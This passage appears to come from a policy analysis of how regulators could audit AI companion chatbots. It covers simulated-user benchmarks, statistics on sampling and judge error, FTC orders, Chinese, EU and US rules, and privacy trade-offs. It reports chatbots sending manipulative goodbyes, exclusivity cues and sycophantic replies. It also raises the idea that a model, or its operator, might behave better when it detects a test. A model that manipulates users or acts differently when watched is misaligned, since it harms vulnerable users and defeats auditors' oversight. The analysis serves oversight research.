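Shen and colleagues simulated users aged 3 to 29 who talked to a companion chatbot for 30 days, with up to seven exchanges a day. After each day, one model summarised the conversation, and the next day the software gave the three most relevant memories to both the chatbot and the simulated user. Another model adjusted numbers between 0 and 1 for the user's state of mind, such as separation anxiety, changing them by at most 0.2 a day. The software turned these numbers into an inner monologue that shaped what the user said next. GPT-4.1 then scored each day's conversation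 from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent).

They ran 432 of these month-long histories on six models and concluded that short tests overestimate safety. They estimated that the results settle only after about 20 days, or 140 exchanges, based on the share of histories whose average score so far was at least as high as their day-one score. By day 30, that share had fallen to about 47%.

A chatbot that never got worse could produce the same decline. The share is 100% on day one by definition. If scores then vary randomly around a steady level, the later average will fall below the first day's score about half the time. The drop is larger for a chatbot that is usually excellent. If it scores 4 on 90% of days and 2 on the rest, at random, only 14% of histories would have an average at or above their first day's score by day 30. Shen and colleagues may be right about deterioration, but this measure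 does not establish it, and a regulator should not treat 20 days as a proven minimum. A comparison of average scores in the first and last weeks would be much easier to interpret.

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much larger benchmark, Memora. It has ten invented users, with an average of 1,991 sessions each over a simulated quarter, or about 22 a day. Software wrote the conversations in advance, and the tested models then answered questions about them. The benchmark therefore measures memory, not manipulation, and can't show how a chatbot's own conduct would have developed. It is still useful for rules about memory. Some questions check whether a model relies on information the user has since changed or deleted, and the tested models often did. An auditor could test an app's delete control in much the same way.

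Auditors could sometimes give a chatbot a ready-made memory of a user instead of building one up over weeks. *PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models with stored information about the user and found a median failure rate above 90% on its test cases for sycophancy caused by memory. The result doesn't show how often such sycophancy happens in ordinary use.

| Test | Length of each run | Continues across sessions? | Uses a live app? |
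|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 1 to 7 turns | No | No |
| *HRGuard* | 5 turns | No | No |
| *The Psychogenic Machine* | 12 turns | No | No |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 20 turns | No | Yes, in half the runs |
| Juneja and Lomidze | 40 exchanges, then scenes of up to 15 turns | Partly | Yes |
| Shen and colleagues | Up to 210 exchanges over 30 simulated days | Yes | No |
| Uddin and colleagues | About 2,000 sessions in the longest version | Yes, but written in advance | No |

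None of these tests puts a live companion app through weeks of conversation and compares its early conduct with its late conduct.

### How many sessions an audit needs

If a chatbot tries to isolate its user in 1% of sessions, the chance of missing this in n independent sessions is 0.99 to the power n, which first falls below 5% when n is 299. An auditor therefore needs 299 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the behaviour appears only from the twentieth session with the same user, each observation takes 20 sessions, and the total rises to 299 × 20 = 5,980.

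At one session a day, 299 accounts running in parallel could complete 5,980 sessions in 20 days. Running one account for 5,980 sessions would not be a substitute, because all the results would depend on a single user's history. The simulation by Shen and colleagues is small by this standard, since its 432 histories cover six models and 24 kinds of risk, which leaves three histories for each combination.

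Proving a breach of a numerical limit is harder than catching one bad session. In the invented case, the user received 11 exclusivity cues in 200 messages during weeks four and five, when the limit was 4 per 100. A chatbot that averaged exactly 4 per 100 would still send 11 or more in 200 messages about 18% of the time. If 50 accounts received cues at the same rate as this user over a total of 10,000 messages, chance would no longer plausibly explain the excess, unless most of the cues came from a few accounts.

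### When the judge is wrong

A larger sample does not correct a judge's bias. Suppose an AI judge catches 90% of exclusivity cues and wrongly flags 2% of other messages. A chatbot that sent a lawful 4 cues per 100 messages would appear to send 5.5 (3.6 real cues and 1.9 false alarms), and its operator would wrongly appear to be in breach.

Comparing early and late weeks reduces the problem because the false alarms affect both. With the same judge, a true rise from 1 cue to 8 would look like a rise from 2.9 to 9.0. The comparison works only if the judge's error rate stays steady, but the judge might well flag cues more readily as a conversation grows more affectionate.

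AI judges can disagree substantially when scoring the same conversations. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) simulated users who either became steadily more attached to a chatbot or, in a control condition, did not. They ran 800 conversations with eight models, and two AI judges scored every reply. The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, but the worst model's score was 7.1 times the best model's under one judge and 2.4 times under the other. The judges also reached different verdicts on 10 of 24 planned comparisons testing whether pressure from the user made a model behave worse. In seven of those 10, they disagreed about the direction of the effect.

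The judges disagreed mainly at the bottom of the scale. One rated 52% of replies as keeping a proper boundary, while the other rated only 9% that way and most as neutral. An auditor using such judges could rank companies with some confidence but could not reliably tell whether a company had crossed a threshold. The judge for *HRGuard* has the same weakness. GPT-4o-mini flagged harmful help in 41% of conversations without safeguards, while another model flagged it in 9% of a largely identical set.

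Human grading is also an imperfect standard. When two research assistants graded the same ChatGPT replies for Kirgis and colleagues, their scores for particular behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the Replika audit, GPT-5's safety labels matched human labels 86.8% of the time. At that rate, about 220 labels in the full set would be wrong, nearly as many as the roughly 250 replies GPT-5 labelled harmful.

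Auditors can measure a judge's mistakes by planting known cues in a set of transcripts and counting how many the judge finds. Poonsiriwong and colleagues planted manipulation at fixed turns in their experiment with human users, though for a different purpose. Auditors also have to give the judge enough of the conversation. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) simulated 157,054 turns based on 18 real cases of harm, but gave its judge each reply without the messages before it. A judge used this way can help enforce a rule about individual outputs, but it can't detect repetition across messages.

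### Artificial users and changing products

A simulated user can't become attached to a chatbot or lonelier from using one, even when auditors instruct it to write like a lonely widower. In the simulation by Shen and colleagues, any growth in the user's separation anxiety reflects another model's prediction of how a person would react. Audits of this kind can therefore show how a chatbot behaves toward someone who appears attached, but not whether that behavior harms people.

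The conversation may also be unrealistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on customer-service tasks and found the simulated users too cooperative, too similar to one another and not realistically frustrated. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. These studies used shopping and service tasks, so the gap between simulated and real users could be larger or smaller in a conversation about loneliness.

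Simulated users who cooperate too much could make a chatbot look safer than it is. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and chatbots. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures involving diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. Other tests err in the opposite direction. Singh and colleagues told their simulated users to keep escalating whatever the chatbot replied, so their results show how models behave under pressure, not how often users encounter that behaviour.

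Some researchers are trying to close the gap between simulated and real users. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses a simulator trained on messages from real users. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) also checks its results against a study of 1,101 people. The human-like behaviour measured by its automated test predicted how human-like the participants found the chatbot. A similar check for exclusivity cues would make an audit much more convincing in court.

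#### The app is not the API

Most tests query a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection for developers' software, rather than through the app that the public uses. The API may leave out the app's instructions, filters and memory. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy tested models mainly through APIs. When they sent the same prompts to four chatbots by both routes, the apps were generally more sycophantic. But on one measure DeepSeek was sycophantic in 82.3% of cases through the API and 43% in the app, so an auditor can't simply adjust API results upwards.

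Products also change without notice. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API version of a model two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. An audit report can therefore describe a product only as it was on the test dates. A regulator would have to repeat audits regularly and might require operators to announce changes to their models.

A model might also behave better if it recognises a test. Singh and colleagues saw no sign of this in the replies, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. An operator could also identify automated accounts by their regular hours or unusual browsers and give them a gentler version of the chatbot. Auditors can vary their accounts' habits and compare the results with conversations that real users have agreed to share.

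#### What the conversation leaves hidden

Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, show how little an outsider can infer about a companion's inner workings. They ran a companion called Lita for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita was supposed to build up a picture of each user and of how it had itself changed. Both functions were faulty because the software compared entries by splitting them at spaces, and the Japanese text had none. The users still rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the midpoint of the scale, but only one of the nine accepted its claim to be changing and growing through their conversations.

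The researchers found the fault by reading the logs and source code rather than by talking to Lita. An outside auditor could record that a companion claims to have grown through its conversations with a user, but could not tell whether the claim is true. That record would be enough to show a violation of a rule that forbids such claims altogether.

### Rules that outside audits can enforce now

Audits are already good enough for many of the rules that a single reply can break. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* used 200 goodbyes per app to tell the most manipulative apps from the least. The same approach would work for Washington's provisions on secrecy and isolation, and it would show how often prohibited replies occur across many accounts, which the state's "reasonable measures" standard calls for. In New York, the auditor would not have to pose as a child, because the law protects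 anyone whose age the operator has not checked.

Some tests avoid the problem of judges almost entirely. To measure one form of sycophancy, Klem and Peters described the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each side, and asked for a one-word verdict each time. A chatbot that told both people they were in the right had contradicted itself, so nobody had to decide what counts as flattery. New York could use a test like this, alongside the one with strong and weak essays, to enforce its ban on sycophancy.

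Rules about design features are even easier to test. An auditor can leave a session open for three hours to see whether the reminder appears, turn off notifications and wait, or test New York's memory clause over two days. A scripted user can also test Oregon's rule on repeated suicidal thoughts by continuing to express them. This test involves a pattern, but a short one, and the law specifies what should happen next.

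Regulators should publish the method for audits that use simulated users, but keep those users' exact profiles and wording private. Otherwise an operator could train its chatbot to pass the test without changing the rest of its behaviour.

Regulators cannot yet rely on outside audits to enforce a numerical limit on exclusivity cues. The arithmetic is manageable, but nobody has shown that a judge can count these cues accurately over weeks of conversation in a live app. Under laws that require proof of harm, such as the EU's ban on manipulation, regulators would also need evidence from real people. For now, a rise in cues across dozens of test accounts would be reasonable grounds for demanding the operator's records, but not for a fine.

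## Inspecting company records, and the privacy cost

Outside testers can see how a chatbot treats an invented user, but only the operator can see how real people respond to it. The operator's servers log when each person opens the app, how long they stay, and whether they come back soon after a notification. When a chatbot brings up something a user confided long ago, the operator can check which stored details its software supplied for that reply. The operator also tests new versions on a random few per cent of users and compares how many return.

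The experiments are the most valuable of these records because random assignment shows whether a change caused an effect. A company that has tried a new farewell on 100,000 people can measure whether it makes them stay longer far more precisely than De Freitas and colleagues could with about 1,200. Analysts can study usage times, notifications and most experiments without reading any conversations, but they need the text to find exclusivity cues and references to things users have confided.

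### The FTC's orders to seven companies

The most detailed public attempt to obtain such records is an FTC study that began in September 2025. It uses section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose (FTC, 2025). The agency sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It did not send them to the makers of Replika, Chai, Nomi or PolyBuzz, although researchers had found manipulative goodbyes on some of these smaller apps.

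The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer 23 numbered items, mostly about the period since January 2022. Several deal with company structure, advertising claims, sexual content and age checks. The following bear most directly on patterns of interaction:

| Item | What the company had to provide | What a regulator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 7(d)–(e) | Revenue from each companion product, and any link the company has drawn between revenue and engagement | Whether longer use pays |
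| 7(f)–(g) | Plans and features to make chat sessions longer or more frequent | Which re-engagement tactics it uses |
| 7(i) | The 100 most popular characters, with the frequency and length of their chats | Which personas hold people longest |
| 8 | Monthly figures for daily sessions and minutes of use, at the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles | How heavy the heavier use is |
| 11 | How hidden instructions, memories and chat history affect replies, with the instructions for the most popular characters | Whether personas are possessive, and how memory works |
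| 12–14 | Assessments of harm before and after launch, and safeguards considered, adopted or rejected | What the company knew and did |
| 17 | Complaint counts, complaints without identifying details, and employees' concerns | What users and staff noticed |
| 18 and 21 | How it measures and categorises behaviour, including signals that trigger a review of minors' use | Which detectors it already has |
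| 19 | Research on harm or on the length and frequency of chats | What its own experiments found |
| 20 | Research on protective settings, whether they were on by default, and how many people opted in | Whether off switches get used |
| 22 | Summaries and inferences drawn from chats, who can see them and how long they last | What the records themselves put at risk |

The definitions make these items broader than they look. The FTC counts a message sent through another channel "to bring the user back to the platform" as an output, so notifications are included. Research includes A/B tests, which are the companies' own experiments on users. Item 7(g) covers features that lengthened sessions as well as features designed to, so a company cannot leave out a tactic just because it emerged in training.

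The FTC did not ask for any figures broken down by how long a user had been using the chatbot. Unless a company had already studied the question, it could answer every item fully without revealing whether its chatbot sends more exclusivity cues in week six than in week one. The requested usage figures also stop at the 95th percentile, which is too low to show the heaviest use. If 1% of users spent six hours a day on an app, the 95th percentile could still be 40 minutes. Adding the 99th and 99.9th percentiles would take the companies almost no extra work.

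The FTC had not published its report by early December 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) in June that he expected to release it "sometime next year". These studies usually take about five years, he said, and the agency had limited the number of companies so that the report would not describe an industry that had since changed shape. Even on that schedule, New York's, Washington's and Colorado's new laws will take effect before legislators can read it. (The subpoenas in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) belong to a separate investigation.)

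Ferguson hopes the study will give lawmakers better evidence than anecdotes, and he wants to understand the market before bringing enforcement cases. The public may learn less than the agency does, because under the order the FTC will report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymous form. For example, the report might describe how notifications affect teenagers without naming the company that ran the experiment.

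### Regular reports to governments

Article 22 of China's Interim Measures (Geopolitechs translation) requires an operator to assess its service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches a companion service or adds related functions. The operator must do so again if new technology changes the service substantially, if serious security risks exist, or if the service passes 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Officials can also demand an assessment.

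Article 23 lists what the operator should examine, including the number and ages of users, how long they use the service, how it identifies and helps users in extreme situations, and how it handles complaints. Under Article 27, provincial officials review the reports in writing every year and may inspect on site. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment, which gives small operators a practical reason to comply.

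The threshold of 100,000 monthly users is low enough to cover many apps that the FTC left out. But the operator assesses itself, and Article 23 does not expressly require the assessment to cover how often its chatbot discourages other relationships or how users' dependence changes over time. The Measures do not require anyone to publish the reports, so researchers gain little from them and users have to trust the officials who read them.

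California made almost the opposite choice. From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts. The reports must not contain identifying information, and the office must publish the data. These reports carry very little privacy risk but also reveal very little. If a company's referrals rise from 10,000 to 20,000, it may have more users, more users in distress, or a more sensitive detector. The total also does not measure exclusivity cues.

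Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology for the state's legislature, concludes in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing, risk assessment and incident reporting. It acknowledges that there is little evidence that particular design features generally cause relational harm, but argues that legislators should act on extreme harms anyway and require companies to supply the missing information. Part of its argument is that a lack of public data delayed action on social media. The argument for disclosure is stronger than the argument for a numerical limit, because not knowing what the limit should be is itself a reason to collect data.

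### Access for researchers and auditors

Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted outside researchers obtain internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being. They apply through a national regulator and must be independent of commercial interests, show that they need the data, and keep it secure. The Commission's detailed rules, adopted in 2025, mention individual engagement histories and A/B test results as examples of data that researchers may request. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken security.

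On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to come under this part of the DSA. OpenAI had until the end of November to comply, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users. They expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising it. If someone asks ChatGPT for a train time and then talks about a divorce until 2 a.m., it is unclear whether researchers could request data on the conversation about the divorce. Article 40 would not normally apply to a dedicated companion app unless it had 45 million monthly users in the EU.

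Independent auditors can see more than most researchers because they work inside the company. The DSA requires the largest services to commission an annual audit. Meta's settlement with the states and California's newest child-safety law also provide for audits. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

As first drafted, California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. That defence might attract companies that would otherwise resist inspection, but a family suing over a death would then have to argue against a certificate based on tests it had never seen. Certifiers might also compete for business by being lenient. Before they could certify developers on relational harm, they would need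 a standard for it, and how many exclusivity cues are too many is still an unanswered question.

### What companies measure themselves

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and that the same percentage had conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Fraser and colleagues put ChatGPT's user base at around 800 million, so each figure represents about 1.2 million people a week. They describe the suicide figure as a share of interactions, but OpenAI was counting users.

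A weekly figure cannot show whether these are the same people each time. If they are, about 1.2 million people were highly attached all year. If they are different people every week, the annual total is about 62 million, most of whom were attached only briefly. OpenAI could resolve this without identifying anyone by publishing how many people showed the signs in, for example, at least ten weeks of the year.

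OpenAI also said it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving such reliance, its automated grader rated an updated GPT-5 as 97% compliant with the behaviour OpenAI wanted, compared with 50% for the previous version. The improvement may well be real, but OpenAI chose the conversations, defined a good reply and ran the grader. Clinicians it asked to judge mental health replies agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a score of 97% suggests more certainty than the experts had.

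Fraser and colleagues call OpenAI's self-regulation world-leading in targeting unhealthy relationships with chatbots, but light on accountability and transparency. Outsiders can check whether a company keeps a promise when the result is visible. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that a watchdog group found some of the product's protections for children did not work as intended. Klein's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026) describes one failure, which was that the product did not promptly report unsafe interactions to parents. A tester can pose as a teenager and wait for the alert, but only OpenAI knows how many real parents should have received one and did not.

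### What a sample of sessions is worth

Suppose an operator gives a regulator 10,000 sessions, 30 from each of about 333 users. Sessions with the same person tend to resemble one another, so they carry less information than 10,000 sessions with different people. Statisticians express the resemblance as a correlation, where 0 means that a user's sessions are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 means that they are identical in the respect being measured. The equivalent number of independent sessions is:

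total sessions ÷ (1 + (sessions per user − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.2), or about 1,470 independent sessions. If the chatbot tried to isolate the user in 1% of the sampled sessions, the regulator could estimate the true rate at roughly 0.5% to 1.5%. With 10,000 independent sessions, the range would have been 0.8% to 1.2%.

By the same formula, 30 sessions from a single user are worth about 4.4 independent ones, 100 are worth about 4.8, and no number is worth more than 5. Reading the additional 70 sessions would reveal a great deal about that user's life while adding almost nothing to the regulator's estimate.

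To enforce an output rule, the regulator should sample one or two sessions from each of many people. This does not work for a pattern rule, because nobody can see escalation in a single session. The regulator has to compare each user's early sessions with later ones, which also cancels out lasting differences between people. Enforcing a pattern rule therefore intrudes much more on each person's privacy, though it affects fewer people.

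### False alerts about individuals

An operator could instead run a detector over everyone's conversations and respond to users who seem to be in a harmful pattern. The gambling-regulation indicators discussed earlier would have been right about one in seven of the users they flagged. A detector that reads the conversations might be more sensitive, but that would help little.

If 1% of a million users are in a harmful pattern, a detector with 90% sensitivity finds 9,000 of those 10,000 people. With 95% specificity, it also wrongly flags 49,500 of the other 990,000, so only about 15% of its 58,500 alerts are correct. At 99% specificity, 48% of alerts would be correct, so operators should work mainly on reducing false alarms. Even the assumed accuracy is optimistic for the rarest signs, such as compulsive return, which the models in the study by Nguyen and colleagues missed.

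Scanning every week makes matters worse. If each week's mistakes were independent, 93% of ordinary users would be falsely flagged at least once in a year. An operator could wait for alerts in two consecutive weeks before acting. On the same assumption, about 77% of these double alerts would be correct. Looking for persistence therefore helps, but mistakes tend to fall on the same people, such as a novelist who writes about jealous lovers every night, so the true gain would be smaller. The operator would also have to store each week's result for every user.

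The same detector is much more useful for estimating how many users are affected than for identifying which ones. In the example, it flags 5.85% of users. A regulator who knows that it wrongly flags 5% of unaffected users and finds 90% of affected ones can calculate that 1% of users are affected, without knowing which alerts were right. This requires accurate error rates. If the detector actually flagged 5.5% of unaffected users, a regulator who assumed 5% would get an estimate of 1.6%.

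### The surveillance objection

Software has to read what a user told a chatbot about their friends to detect whether the chatbot is turning the user against them. The people who most need protection may have confided things they have told nobody else, and some would stop confiding if they knew the operator was assessing them. Rules meant to catch manipulation could therefore deprive an isolated person of a conversation that was helping.

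China's Measures show the conflict within a single law. Operators must be able to warn about overdependence and must identify risks to users, while protecting their privacy. According to Geopolitechs, they must also encrypt conversations, control access to them, let users delete their history, and obtain separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information. Even with these protections, operators still need to analyse the conversations. If a user clearly expresses an intention to commit suicide, the operator must promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact. That could save a life, but it could also mean calling the father of a student who is hiding her sexuality from him.

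Detection creates a lasting judgment about a person that the conversations alone do not contain, and others can search for that judgment, demand it in a lawsuit or buy it. A regulator could reply that the privacy is already gone, since operators process every message to generate a reply and many already filter messages for dangerous content. On this view, forbidding further analysis would leave the company with the same conversations and only stop it from using them to protect people. I think this reply is partly right, but it does not account for the added judgment.

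Character.AI's bankruptcy illustrates the danger. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that when consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The company's privacy policy also said that it did not sell personal information for money. Yet *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company put chats about self-harm and eating disorders up for sale, along with some users' risk scores. The states complained in November that the proposed deal neither limited what the buyer could do with the data nor required it to honour deletion requests.

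*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* gives the winning bid as more than $32 million in cash, plus other consideration, for the app, its brand, its models and other assets. The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says that the buyer will maintain its privacy standards. Even if both claims are true, a user whom Character.AI flagged in 2025 could not have known who would hold their risk score in 2027. A law that requires detection should therefore set an early deletion date for risk scores, forbid their use in advertising, and keep them out of any sale.

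### Learning about the product without reading the user

*Aggregate statistics* are the simplest alternative to handing over conversations. The operator could calculate how each user's rate of exclusivity cues changed between the first and sixth weeks, then give the regulator only the distribution. This would reveal escalation, which the FTC's percentiles cannot, and no official would see a chat. Software would still have to process the chats inside the company, and the regulator would have to trust the software's labels. Outside auditors could check those labels by planting known cues in test transcripts. Totals for very small groups could still identify people, but withholding them might also hide the users at greatest risk.

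The user's phone could label messages and send back a weekly total. This would add only limited privacy, because most chatbots run on the operator's servers and the text has already left the phone. It would, however, avoid creating a central file of risk scores, and the app could show the result to the user alone. But nobody else could examine the labelling mistakes. A regulator who saw 11 cues in 200 messages could not check whether they were manipulation or dialogue from a romance story, and counts would be incomplete for people who switch between a phone and a laptop.

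*Donated conversations* keep the wording and the context, and the donors agree to share them. European data protection law already lets people obtain a copy of much of their data, and China's Measures require a copying option. But donors can hold back embarrassing chats, and their exports usually leave out the persona's hidden instructions and any record of experiments the donors were part of. Donors may also reveal other people's secrets, as when a woman shares messages about her sister's abortion without her sister's consent.

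*Auditing product experiments* seems the best place to start, because it examines the company's choices rather than the user's life. A regulator could require operators to record every test that changes a persona, memory, notifications or replies to goodbyes, along with its effect on how long people stay and how often they return. An operator could also withhold notifications from a random 1% of users for three months and compare how often the two groups open the app. The difference would show how many visits the notifications cause. Simply counting returns after notifications would not show this, because some people would have come back anyway.

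In the GPT-4o episode, an inspector could have seen the rise in daily visits before release without opening a chat, but might have taken it for good news, as a company would. The register should therefore include measures that can count against a product, such as how often people keep chatting after saying goodbye and how often they turn off notifications. It should also report figures for heavy users separately, so that the average does not hide them.

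Even a complete register of tests would miss changes the company released without testing and effects that appear only after a test ends. Companies might respond by running fewer tests, unless the law required one before any major change to how a companion handles relationships. And if a test finds that people stayed ten minutes longer, someone still has to ask them or, with their permission, read what they wrote to learn whether they were glad to stay.
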